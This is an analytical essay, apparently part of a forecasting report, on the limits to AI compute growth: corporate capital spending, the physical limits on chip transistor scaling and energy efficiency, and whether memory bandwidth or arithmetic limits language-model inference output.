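Company cash can limit AI spending well before world output does. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's capital spending of $51.4 billion was 121% of the cash its business generated, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. It sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, and its plan for the year requires another $63 billion to $73 billion of capital spending in the fourth quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that Alphabet's future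 commitments total $1.08 trillion and extend past 2031. Such long commitments are hard to reverse, so spending may be slow to adjust if demand disappoints.

Investors have become less willing to pay for AI stocks. Alphabet's shares fell 9.79% in after-hours trading when it published its third-quarter results, according to Eastmoney's *谷歌Q3营收1276亿美元 AI烧钱更猛了 现金流亮红灯* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. reported in December 2026 that the PHLX index of chip stocks had lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling stock, which matters more now that companies are spending more than their cash flow. But share prices are poor evidence about how many tokens customers want, since investors can doubt that a product will be profitable even when it sells out.

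If capital spending stopped growing, the compute sold each year would still rise by 30% to 49% as chips improved. A cautious forecaster can use that rate as the low case and 2.5× a year as the central case. Growth of 4× a year makes sense as a high case for a year or two, while the leading labs can still take a larger share of the world's chips.

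## Transistor counts and the physical limits of a chip

The low case for growth in compute, 30% to 49% a year on a flat budget, assumes that chips will keep improving. Much of the past improvement came from shrinking transistors, the microscopic switches that carry out a chip's arithmetic. Transistors cannot shrink indefinitely, so several researchers have used physics to estimate when the gains will end.

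### What a transistor count predicts

Across Nvidia's last three generations of data-centre chips, the transistor count is a good guide to speed on 16-bit numbers. The H100's figures in the table come from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). The B200's speed and power come from EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), and Rubin's speed comes from Nvidia. Rubin's power rating is the least certain number because it comes from an unofficial page, AgentWiki's *Nvidia Vera Rubin*, which gives 1.8 kilowatts for an efficient setting and 2.3 kilowatts for a faster one.

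| | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors (billions) | 80 | 208 | 336 |
| Processor dies | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 16-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) | 0.99 | 2.25 | 4.0 |
| 16-bit teraFLOP/s per billion transistors | 12.4 | 10.8 | 11.9 |
| Power rating (watts) | 700 | 1,000 | 1,800–2,300 |
| 16-bit teraFLOP/s per watt | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.7–2.2 |
| Watts per square centimetre of processor | 86 | 63 | 113–144 |

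Speed per transistor in the 16-bit format stayed within a 15% band, so anyone who knew Rubin's transistor count in advance could have estimated its 16-bit speed closely. The count predicts speed in other formats poorly, because Nvidia chooses which circuits to use its transistors for. From the H100 to Rubin, the transistor count rose 4.2-fold, 8-bit speed about ninefold and ordinary 32-bit speed only about twofold. From Blackwell to Rubin, 4-bit training speed rose 3.5-fold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, while the transistor count rose only 1.6-fold.

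The link between transistor count and speed is even weaker in ordinary processors. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) reports that transistor counts rose from about 100 million in the mid-2000s to over 10 billion in 2020. Clock speeds had already stalled at 3 to 4 gigahertz, and the speed of a single core has barely changed since 2010.

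### The end of Dennard scaling

For about three decades, smaller transistors brought more computing without more heat. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM. The power a transistor uses for switching is roughly its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) × voltage² × switching frequency. If every dimension shrinks by a factor of 1.4, twice as many transistors fit in the same area. Capacitance and voltage each fall by a factor of 1.4, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as often. Each transistor uses half the power, so a chip of the same area uses no more power than before.

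In the mid-2000s, engineers became unable to lower transistor voltages further without unacceptable leakage, noise and reliability problems, according to *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling*, a policy paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. At room temperature, even an ideal transistor needs 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold. In theory a transistor can switch at 36 millivolts, but its "on" current would then be only about four times its "off" current. Today's chips run at roughly 0.7 volts.

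If voltage and frequency stay fixed, the same shrink cuts each transistor's power by a factor of only 1.4. Doubling the transistors on a 700-watt chip would then raise its power to about 1,000 watts.

Transistors leak current even when they are off. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion transistors of an older design would lose 520 watts to this leakage, compared with about a hundredth of a watt for the fin-shaped transistors that chipmakers adopted in the 2010s.

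### Die area, on-chip memory and heat

Chipmakers print a die by shining light through a patterned mask, and one exposure covers only a limited area. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* puts the limit at around 800 square millimetres. The H100 die already measured 814 square millimetres, so Nvidia could not make a single die larger.

Memory cells on the processor die hold the data that the arithmetic units need next. Katti and colleagues report that these cells face severe limits on shrinking below about 10 nanometres. If cells that no longer shrink fill half of a die and engineers halve the area of everything else, the die becomes only 25% smaller, and transistor density rises 1.33-fold instead of twofold.

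Reducing on-chip memory would save area but increase energy use. According to estimates that Ho and colleagues collected, fetching one bit from external memory takes about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses as much energy as about 500 operations.

The energy turns into heat, which has to leave through the chip's surface. The H100 gives off 86 watts per square centimetre and Rubin well over 100, compared with about 6 for a 1,500-watt hotplate 18 centimetres across. The two chip figures are somewhat too high because they are based on power ratings that include the HBM. Spreading the circuits out would make them easier to cool, but signals would take longer to travel between them, since even light travels only 16 centimetres in one H100 clock cycle.

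NVIDIA specifies coolant that enters the Rubin rack at 45°C, and modern processors run at up to about 100°C, so the chip can be at most about 55 degrees hotter than the coolant. If a chip gives off twice as much heat per square centimetre, the thermal resistance between it and the coolant must be halved to keep the same temperature difference.

### Where recent growth came from

The transistor count of a package is the number of dies times the area of each die times the number of transistors per unit of area.

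| | Transistors per package | Dies | Area per die | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 to B200 | 2.6× | 2× | 0.98× | 1.3× |
| B200 to Rubin | 1.6× | 1× | 1× | 1.6× |
| H100 to Rubin | 4.2× | 2× | 0.98× | 2.1× |

On a log scale, the second die accounts for about half of the growth in transistor count from the H100 to Rubin. The density gain from Blackwell to Rubin is probably a little overstated. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia moved Rubin's external links onto two small separate dies, which left more room on the main ones. AgentWiki describes the 336 billion transistors as including those on the small dies.

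Joining dies makes a package faster, but it does not increase the computing power that a factory gets from each wafer. The 16-bit speed of each die doubled in the four years from the H100 to Rubin, growing 1.19× a year. A forecast of total supply that multiplies the number of wafers by growth in speed per package would wrongly count the second die's extra silicon as a technical improvement.

Each extra die also needs power and packaging. Four Rubin dies running at their present speed would draw between 3.6 and 4.6 kilowatts. NVIDIA already lists 12 chips in each Rubin package, a count that matches two processors, two link dies and eight stacks of HBM.

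### Speed per watt

FLOP/s per watt grew about 1.28× a year from 2010 to 2024. Efficiency grew faster before 2000, doubling every 1.57 years (1.55× a year), a pattern known as Koomey's law. EPRI puts growth since 2000 at 1.30× a year.

The energy efficiency of leading chips may have improved faster. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives 1.40× a year, and EPRI's version of that estimate, from nine widely used AI chips, has a confidence interval of 1.3× to 1.6×. The newest update, in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (November 2026), repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which corresponds to 29% a year. Growth of 40% would double efficiency in about two years. In Epoch AI's example, the B200 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from four years earlier, which is 1.32× a year and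 closer to the lower rate.

The choice of number format matters more with Rubin. From the H100 to Rubin, speed per watt grew only 1.05× to 1.12× a year in the 16-bit format, but 1.28× to 1.36× in the 8-bit format. Rubin is no more efficient than the B200 on 16-bit numbers and may be less so.

Power savings look better in the equipment around the chip. EPRI estimates that a large cluster needs around 1,500 watts for each H100, more than twice the chip's own rating. Nvidia's 100-megawatt design allots 2,500 watts to each Rubin chip, at most 1.4 times its rating. On these figures, 16-bit speed per watt of the whole site grew 1.25× a year. But Nvidia's figure comes from a design, and little overhead remains to remove. I therefore use 1.28× as the central rate and 1.4× as the optimistic one. Over ten years, these rates would multiply efficiency by 12 and 29.

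### Predicting when GPUs stop improving

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* describes a model that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fitted in 2022 to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Two variables explained 95% of the variation in the logarithm of 32-bit speed. They were the number of cores, which are small units that work in parallel, and process size, the figure in nanometres that manufacturers use to name each generation of transistors. In the model, a GPU with ten times as many cores is about eight times as fast, and halving the process size multiplies its speed by a further 1.3.

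"Predicting GPU Performance" extends the trends in transistor size and core count until each reaches a limit. Transistors stop shrinking at a process size somewhere above 0.7 nanometres, which is wider than a silicon atom, and probably below 3. After that, designers can add cores only by giving each one fewer transistors. The lowest number on record was 600,000 per core, and GPUs used for machine learning had at least 2.4 million, so the model draws the minimum from a range around those values. In 1,000 simulations, the median year was 2030 for transistors to stop shrinking and 2033 for core counts to stop growing. GPU performance stopped improving between 2027 and 2035 in these simulations, at 10^14 to 10^15 32-bit FLOP/s.

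Those dates are for the best GPUs. For the median GPU, the final stop comes in 2039 instead of 2033, with a range of 2032 to 2044.

Rubin's ordinary 32-bit speed is 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is already within the range predicted for the ceiling. Each of its two dies is only about as fast in this format as the H100's single die was in 2022. This doesn't necessarily mean that progress has plateaued early, because the number of transistors per die doubled over the same period and Nvidia used the added transistors for shorter formats. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also left out tensor cores, the special circuits that do most AI arithmetic. With these, Rubin reaches 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s in a shortened 32-bit format, twice the top of their range. Their forecast may still prove right about ordinary 32-bit speed, but that speed is a poor guide to AI performance.

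The size limit is hard to test because process names no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip. At the study's halving time of 4.8 years, the 3-nanometre process used for Rubin would be followed by a 1.5-nanometre process in about 2031, close to the predicted date. But Ho and colleagues put the distance between neighbouring transistor gates on a 3-nanometre process at about 48 nanometres, and a 2022 industry roadmap expects that distance to fall only to 38 nanometres by 2037.

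Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also expected larger chips to help little, since they assumed that speed rises as the square root of area. The B200 has 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100, mostly from extra area, and is 2.3 times as fast on 16-bit numbers. Under the square-root rule, it would be only about 1.6 times as fast.

### How efficient conventional chips can become

Ho and colleagues estimated a ceiling on operations per joule, which is the same quantity as FLOP/s per watt. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

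energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

They gave each input a range for the best chip that could ever exist. All the figures are for 4-bit operations.

| Input | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 joules | 10^-18 joules |
| Switches, and wires charged, per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
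| Wire capacitance per centimetre | 0.2 picofarads | 2 picofarads (today's value) |
| Wire length per transistor | 12.5 nanometres | 190 nanometres |
| Voltage | 0.1 volts | 0.6 volts |

Random draws from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule for the ceiling with 4-bit numbers. The authors assumed that the energy of an operation rises with the square of the number's length, so the ceiling for 16-bit numbers is 16 times lower, at 2.9 × 10^14. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. EPRI gives the study's range for this improvement as 50 to 1,000 times.

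On 16-bit numbers Rubin does about 2 × 10^12 operations per joule, so the central estimate leaves it room for a further 145-fold gain.

| Ceiling relative to the H100 | Room left above Rubin | Year reached at 1.28× | Year reached at 1.40× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50× | 35× | 2041 | 2037 |
| 207× | 145× | 2047 | 2041 |
| 1,000× | 700× | 2053 | 2046 |

Even the earliest of these dates is more than ten years away, but progress will probably slow before it stops. Reaching the ceiling would also require improvements well beyond current industry plans. The 2022 roadmap projects constant wire capacitance and a drop in voltage to about 0.6 volts. Combined with smaller gate spacing, this cuts the energy of charging a wire by a factor of only 1.7 by 2037. Sustaining an improvement of 1.28× a year until then requires a factor of 15, so designers would also need to charge about one-ninth as many wires per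 operation.

Katti and colleagues suggest a much closer limit, with an energy floor for conventional chips of around 100 femtojoules per operation (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule). They cite Ho and colleagues among their sources, but Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the floor is 0.2 femtojoules, and Rubin's 4-bit operations already use 50 to 70. An energy floor per operation means little without the number format it applies to.

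### The Landauer limit

Erasing a bit means resetting it to a fixed value whatever it held before. In 1961, Rolf Landauer showed that this must release a minimum amount of heat:

minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 kelvins, roughly room temperature, this comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

To compare a chip with the limit, a forecaster has to decide how many bits each operation erases. Ho and colleagues put the minimum for a 4-bit operation at 30 switches and scale it with the square of the number of bits, which gives 480 switches for a 16-bit operation. If each switch erases one bit, the least possible energy is 480 × 2.9 × 10^-21, or 1.4 × 10^-18 joules. Rubin uses about 5 × 10^-13 joules per operation, which is 360,000 times as much. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting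 Effective Physical Limits?* gives a similar ratio, about a million.

At 1.28× a year, chips would take 52 years to close that gap. After ten more years, they would still be about 30,000 times above the limit. Conventional chips would reach their own limit long before they closed the gap, partly because storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times the Landauer minimum and partly because wires use energy too. The Landauer limit does not apply to reversible computing, in which circuits recover energy instead of erasing bits, but engineers have not yet made this practical for large chips.

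### Will physics stop progress by a given year?

Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* presents the usual argument that progress in GPUs is nearing its end. GPU computing power depends mainly on smaller transistors and more cores, and physics limits how small a transistor can be. This is a good reason to expect slower gains per die in the 2030s, but it doesn't show when AI compute will stop growing, because designers have other ways to improve chips.

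Shorter number formats have recently been the largest source of improvement, but they can't shrink much more. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 update, AI formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to go further. On Rubin, going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers makes arithmetic 4.4 times as fast, while going from 8-bit to 4-bit only doubles its speed. EPRI assumes that a switch to 8-bit training would raise annual efficiency growth from 33% to 52%, but only for five years.

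Specialised circuits have more room for improvement. Ho and colleagues divided the H100's transistor count by the number of 16-bit operations it completes per clock cycle and got about 148,000 transistors per operation. They guess that at least a third of these serve 16-bit arithmetic. A bare multiplier needs about 4,800, so the H100 uses around ten times as many transistors for this arithmetic as bare multipliers would, although some of the extra ones are control circuitry that any useful chip needs.

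More radical designs have yet to show a comparable gain. Intel's Loihi 2, which imitates how brain cells signal to each other, does about 15 trillion operations per second per watt. Katti and colleagues compare this with 5.65 trillion for the H100. The difference equals about four years of ordinary progress, but Loihi 2 does less than a hundredth as many operations per second in total as the H100. Katti and colleagues do not expect such chips to work alongside GPUs in data-centre racks soon.

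Stacking dies shortens the wires between them, which saves energy because moving data uses so much of it, but it also makes the dies harder to cool. If two Rubin dies were stacked and ran at full speed, their heat would have to leave through half the area, at more than 200 watts per square centimetre. Stacking memory on a processor is easier to cool because memory gives off less heat. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu left stacking out of their model.

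Sending a bit off a chip takes 1 to 10 picojoules today. Optical links, which carry data as light, could reduce that energy, but they do not make the arithmetic more efficient.

*AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) combines all of these approaches with better AI models and aims for a thousandfold gain in the efficiency of training and inference within ten years, which means doubling every year. The trend of 1.28× a year would supply a factor of 12, so other changes would have to supply a further factor of more than 80. The thousandfold gain is a goal for redesigning models and hardware together, and it should not replace the measured trend in a forecast.

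If physical limits ended the gains in speed per watt, companies could still add compute by buying more chips, but their electricity needs would grow as fast as their compute.

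## Testing whether memory bandwidth limits useful output

Buying more chips adds useful compute only if memory can supply data to their arithmetic units fast enough. A chip that spends most of its time waiting for data still takes up space and power, but it produces far fewer tokens than it could at its rated speed. How long chips wait depends on the model, the length of the text and the number of people sharing the hardware.

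### The roofline rule

In their 1995 paper on the memory wall, Wulf and McKee worked out when slow memory limits an ordinary processor. Such a processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache and fetches everything else from slower main memory. Its average wait is

average wait = p × cache time + (1 − p) × main memory time

where p is the share of requests that the cache can answer. Wulf and McKee assumed that one instruction in five refers to memory. Once the average wait is longer than the time needed to execute five instructions, a faster processor no longer finishes the program any sooner. If the cache answers 99% of requests in the time of one instruction, the processor reaches that point when main memory takes about 400 times as long.

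AI chips read long, predictable streams of data, so bandwidth matters more to them than the wait for any single item. Engineers use a rule called the roofline, which Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, apply to language models:

attainable speed = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves. If we plot speed against intensity, the line slopes upward until it reaches the chip's peak speed, then runs flat. It flattens at an intensity equal to the chip's peak FLOP/s divided by its memory bandwidth. In the 8-bit format, that is about 600 FLOP per byte for an H100 and 910 for Rubin.

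A program that does 100 FLOP per byte runs at 17% of an H100's peak speed and 11% of Rubin's. Rubin runs it 5.7 times as fast as the H100 because it has 5.7 times the bandwidth. A forecaster who used 8-bit arithmetic speed would expect Rubin to run it about nine times as fast.

### A trillion weights on one rack

The same reasoning explains the times in Emberson and Sevilla's example of Kimi K2.6 on an Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. The rack does 720 petaFLOP/s on 4-bit numbers and half that on 8-bit numbers, and it reads memory at 576 terabytes per second. The model's weights are in 4-bit format, and the KV cache, which holds stored results from earlier text, is in 8-bit format. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back.

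In prefill, the weights require 2 × 32 billion × 8,000 = 5.1 × 10^14 FLOP per user, which takes 0.7 milliseconds. Attention adds about 0.3 milliseconds, for a total of 1 millisecond per user. The rack reads the 500 gigabytes of weights once, in 0.9 milliseconds, however many users there are. Writing each user's stored results takes almost no time.

For 1,000 output tokens, decode reads the weights 1,000 times, which takes 868 milliseconds. Each pass also reads every user's stored results, which take up 35 kilobytes per token for an average of about 8,500 tokens. These reads add 0.5 milliseconds per user over the whole reply.

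The arithmetic time for decode is less clear, because Emberson and Sevilla give 0.3 milliseconds per user when they derive it and 0.5 when they combine it with the other times. Kimi K2.6's design supports the lower figure. Its weights require 64 billion FLOP per output token, or 0.09 milliseconds for 1,000 tokens. It also has 61 layers with 64 attention heads each, and in decode each head does about 2 × 1,024 operations for every token of earlier text. This adds 68 billion FLOP per output token, or 0.19 milliseconds for 1,000 tokens, bringing the total to 0.28 milliseconds.

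| Stage | Arithmetic, per user | Data movement, whatever the number of users | Data movement, per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 1.0 ms | 0.9 ms | 0.0005 ms |
| Decode | 0.3 ms | 868 ms | 0.5 ms |

When the next users' prefill overlaps with decode, the crossover comes where total arithmetic equals total data movement:

number of users = fixed reading time ÷ (arithmetic per user − data movement per user)

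With 0.5 milliseconds of decode arithmetic, the crossover is 869 ÷ (1.5 − 0.5), or about 870 users. With 0.3 milliseconds, it is 869 ÷ (1.3 − 0.5), or about 1,090. Beyond the crossover, extra users don't raise the rack's total output, and each of them gets a slower reply.

Longer inputs lower the crossover. At 25,000 tokens, prefill takes about 5 milliseconds of arithmetic per user, because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the input's length. Decode adds 0.7 milliseconds of arithmetic and 1.6 milliseconds of data movement. The same formula puts the crossover at about 210 users, while Emberson and Sevilla give 130, perhaps because their full model calculates the time for attention separately from the time for other arithmetic. Both figures are far below the crossover for 8,000 tokens.

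Arithmetic never limits decode alone in this example, because each user adds 0.5 milliseconds of data movement but only 0.3 of arithmetic. Patel and Singh make the same point about attention in general. Users can share one reading of the weights, but each user has their own stored results, so a larger batch doesn't make attention less dependent on memory. Arithmetic limits the rack only when prefill adds enough work.

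### Calibrating the model against real runs

Chips rarely reach their rated speeds, so Emberson and Sevilla adjusted their formulas to match 111 test runs from SemiAnalysis' InferenceX database. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design as K2.6, on Nvidia GPUs in various settings. The researchers chose three adjustments that minimized the typical error in the predicted times to the first token and between later tokens. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token.

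Before calibration, the formulas overestimated output fivefold on average, though by less in runs with high output. The largest tests also used far fewer than the 72 chips in a full rack, so applying the calibration to a full rack is an extrapolation.

The formulas leave out the time that chips spend exchanging partial results, so the fit counts that time as slow memory, and the 30% figure reflects more than memory performance. Still, if both efficiencies are right, memory is the limit much more often than we would expect from the rated speeds. With the 8,000-token inputs, the crossover moves to between 4,500 and 8,700 users, depending on which decode figure we use.

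The operator can serve that many people only if they accept slower replies. The table applies the calibrated efficiencies and the 0.3-millisecond decode figure to two reply speeds. It also shows the effect of speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. Emberson and Sevilla estimate that this triples decode output at a fixed number of users. The table excludes the arithmetic done on wrong guesses.

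| Speed for each user | Speculative decoding | Users per rack | Total tokens per second | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 tokens per second | No | 11,800 | 410,000 | Arithmetic, narrowly |
| 35 tokens per second | Yes | 13,500 | 470,000 | Arithmetic |
| 100 tokens per second | No | 1,260 | 130,000 | Bandwidth |
| 100 tokens per second | Yes | 4,170 | 420,000 | Arithmetic |

At 100 tokens per second without speculative decoding, the rack's output falls by more than two-thirds, and its arithmetic units are busy only a quarter of the time. Bandwidth therefore limits output most when operators promise fast replies. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) analyzes this trade-off between cost and speed for popular models, with limits on arithmetic, memory, network bandwidth and delay.

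### How many tokens the world's racks could produce

Emberson and Sevilla scaled their calibrated result to the 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 newer GB300 racks that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. They required at least 35 tokens per second for each user. The table gives their estimates. Its last column shows what the same racks could produce if arithmetic were the only limit and ran at 65% of its rated speed.

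| Input tokens per request | Estimated output (tokens per second) | Output with arithmetic as the only limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 27 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 0.4 billion |

The columns are so close that arithmetic seems to account for most of the estimate, especially for long inputs. More bandwidth would therefore raise these totals only a little. Emberson and Sevilla also expect arithmetic to be the limit in the long run. They project that output will grow 3.4× a year, in line with compute, because the bandwidth of shipped chips is growing faster than their compute.

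Their range covers only the two kinds of rack, which hold about 40% of the world's AI compute. Multiplying it by 2.5 to cover the rest would overstate the total, because older chips produce much less output per FLOP.

The estimate also treats each request as new text, but coding agents reuse stored results for most of their input, at a rate SemiAnalysis describes as extremely high. This reuse reduces prefill arithmetic but not decode's memory reads, so it can make bandwidth the limit. The formulas give the following results at rated speeds for a 128,000-token input and 1,000 tokens of output.

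| Share of input reused | Arithmetic per user | Data movement per user | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89 ms | 8 ms | 11 users |
| 80% | 20 ms | 8 ms | 70 users |
| 95% | 7 ms | 8 ms | Never |

With 95% reuse, each extra user adds more data movement than arithmetic, so bandwidth is the limit no matter how many people share the rack. With the calibrated efficiencies, this happens at about 84% reuse. Emberson and Sevilla say that long-context work is more deeply limited by memory than short requests. By the same formulas, this is true for agents that reuse most of their history but false for a long document that the model reads once.

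### An index of performance on agent work

Li's Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, estimates each chip's output on a fixed agent workload from its arithmetic speed, memory and links to other chips. It expresses the result as a multiple of the output of Nvidia's GB300. A chip's score can therefore rise when Nvidia improves the links around it, even if the chip stays the same.

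Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for agent work, but only 2.5 times its 8-bit arithmetic speed. It also reports that a GB300 in a 72-chip rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of the same silicon in an eight-chip server.

Fast links between chips matter partly because a large model has so many weights to read and store. Eight of these chips can together read memory at 64 terabytes per second, so they need 7.8 milliseconds to read Kimi K2.6's weights once, while 72 chips need 0.9 milliseconds. Each eight-chip server must also hold its own copy of the weights, which leaves less memory for users' stored results. A larger group can spread one copy across all its chips if the links are fast enough for them to work together.

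Li found that the world's capacity for agent work grew 4.6× in a year while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6×, so capacity per unit of compute rose about 1.8×. The most likely reason is that buyers moved to newer chips in large linked groups. On the figures above, a GB300 does ten times as much agent work per unit of 8-bit compute as an H100. If these were the only two chips, a rise in the GB300's share of all compute from 20% to 44% would be enough to explain the gap.

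Such a gain is partly a one-time change. Once nearly all chips are in large racks, agent capacity can outgrow compute only if new generations improve memory and links faster than arithmetic. A forecaster should not extend the 4.6× rate for many years based on a single year's change.

Tests on real hardware also show a large gap between old and new chips. Artificial Analysis replays recorded coding-agent sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at once while meeting targets for reply speed and time to first token. NVIDIA reports that a GB300 in a 72-chip rack served 57.5 agents and an H200 served 1.4, a 41-fold difference, although the GB300 has only 1.7 times the memory bandwidth.

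Speed targets probably explain part of that ratio. Eight H200s take 13 milliseconds to read Kimi K2.6's weights at rated speed, or 43 milliseconds at 30% efficiency. If each pass read all the weights, a server at 30% efficiency could give each user at most 23 tokens a second without speculative decoding, so it would miss a target of 35 tokens a second even with one user. Ratios between old and new chips can become very large near such a threshold, and a looser target would shrink them.

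### The argument that memory is the main limit

Ma and Patterson argue that decode makes inference inherently dependent on memory and that current trends are making the problem worse. They list six developments in AI models. Models that use only some of their weights for each token can be much larger without needing more arithmetic, but the chips still have to store all of the weights. Reasoning models write long hidden drafts, which add to the results the chips must store. Longer inputs, images and video, and documents fetched from databases also put more pressure on memory. Only the sixth, diffusion, mainly needs more arithmetic, because a diffusion model produces all its tokens at once and then refines them.

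They also complain that nobody had designed a GPU or a Google TPU solely for language model inference. Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid external memory by filling their chips with fast on-chip memory, but models soon outgrew it, and both companies had to add external memory.

This argument is strong for decode but weaker for inference as a whole, because in the 8,000-token example prefill accounts for about three-quarters of the arithmetic and can keep the chips busy while decode waits for memory. Ma and Patterson acknowledge that batching makes decode less dependent on memory. Their evidence for a widening gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth also ends in 2022, and bandwidth has recently grown at least as fast as arithmetic speed in shipped chips.

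### Ways to get by with less bandwidth

Batching raises output the most. In a November 2026 test by MLCommons, the industry group behind the MLPerf benchmarks, a system built on Nvidia's Rubin rack produced 804 tokens a second for five simultaneous requests and 48,929 for 1,536, as Nexithon Technologies reports. Total output rose 61-fold, while the speed for each user fell only fivefold, from 161 to 32 tokens a second. If each user's time per token is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the number of users, these two results imply 6.1 milliseconds plus 0.016 milliseconds per user. Output would then level off at around 61,000 tokens a second, so the run with 1,536 requests reached 80% of the maximum. In that run, some users waited more than nine seconds for their first token.

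Model designers have reduced the data that each user adds. In the original design, every attention head stores its own results. Patel and Singh calculate that GPT-3 would need 618 gigabytes of stored results for a single 128,000-token text in 16-bit format, more than its 350 gigabytes of weights. Later designs let groups of heads share results, and the method in Kimi K2.6 compresses them. Without compression, each token of earlier text would take up about 1 megabyte instead of 35 kilobytes. In the 8,000-token example, the rack would then need about 15 milliseconds per user to move data and about 1 for arithmetic, so bandwidth would be the limit at any batch size. Compression roughly quadruples the arithmetic for attention in decode, which is worthwhile when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle.

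Speculative decoding also uses idle arithmetic capacity to reduce memory reads. Emberson and Sevilla estimate a gain of only 1.6 to 2 times across a whole request, because speculation doesn't help with prefill. There is no gain once arithmetic is the limit.

Shorter number formats raise output without necessarily changing which resource limits it. On a Blackwell rack, going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights halves the bytes to read and doubles arithmetic speed, so reading and arithmetic each take half as long and the limit stays the same. On Rubin, going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers speeds up arithmetic by much more than it shrinks the data, so memory becomes the limit more often. According to Patel and Singh, engineers can compress weights to three or four bits with little loss of accuracy. The intermediate results are harder to shorten because a few values are about 100 times larger than the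 rest.

Operators can also give prefill and decode to separate chips. Prefill accounts for only about 0.1% of the data movement in the 8,000-token example, so it makes little use of expensive HBM. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) cites Nvidia's Rubin CPX as an early example of a more specialised inference chip, and argues that a single design suits agents poorly because the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth varies so much between uses. Separation reduces the HBM needed for prefill but not for decode. The decode chips no longer have prefill work to fill their idle arithmetic units, so bandwidth limits them at any batch size.

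Nexithon Technologies summarises a 2026 paper on a serving system called TaiChi, which found that shared chips work better when the first token must come quickly, and separate chips work better when later tokens must come quickly. TaiChi combines the two arrangements, and completed up to 40% more requests within the time limits for both first and later tokens than the best system that used only one arrangement.

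Cheaper storage can relieve a different shortage, that of HBM capacity. The storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran 512 simultaneous coding sessions on a server with eight GPUs. With HBM alone, the server spent 60% of its prefill work recomputing text it had already processed. When the companies added shared flash storage, each GPU produced 3.7 times as many tokens per hour. WEKA sells such storage, so it had a reason to choose a test in which HBM would run out. The result still shows that a shortage of memory capacity can look like a shortage of arithmetic capacity, because the chips spend time repeating work.

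Ma and Patterson propose stacking flash memory like HBM. By their rough comparison, one such stack would hold 512 gigabytes and read at 1.6 terabytes per second, the same speed as an HBM stack that holds 48. A single flash stack could hold all of Kimi K2.6's weights, but reading them would take 0.3 seconds, so it could support only three passes a second. Flash therefore helps with capacity much more than with bandwidth. To increase bandwidth, they favour placing processors next to the memory, which they estimate could give two to five times as much bandwidth per watt. Processors stacked directly on the memory are harder to cool, but decode needs little arithmetic, so it could use slow, low-power ones.

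### How to tell whether bandwidth is the limit

Bandwidth limits a rack at any batch size if moving each user's data takes longer than doing that user's arithmetic. This happens with agents that reuse nearly all their history, and with chips that do only decode. Otherwise, bandwidth is the limit only while the rack serves fewer users than the crossover number. An operator may be below that number because demand is low, the memory cannot hold more users' stored results, or the promised reply speed leaves too little time for a larger batch.

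A direct test changes one resource and keeps the others fixed. If output rises in proportion to arithmetic speed, arithmetic is the limit, but if output barely changes, something else is. An engineer can run this test on one machine by lowering the processor and memory clock speeds separately.

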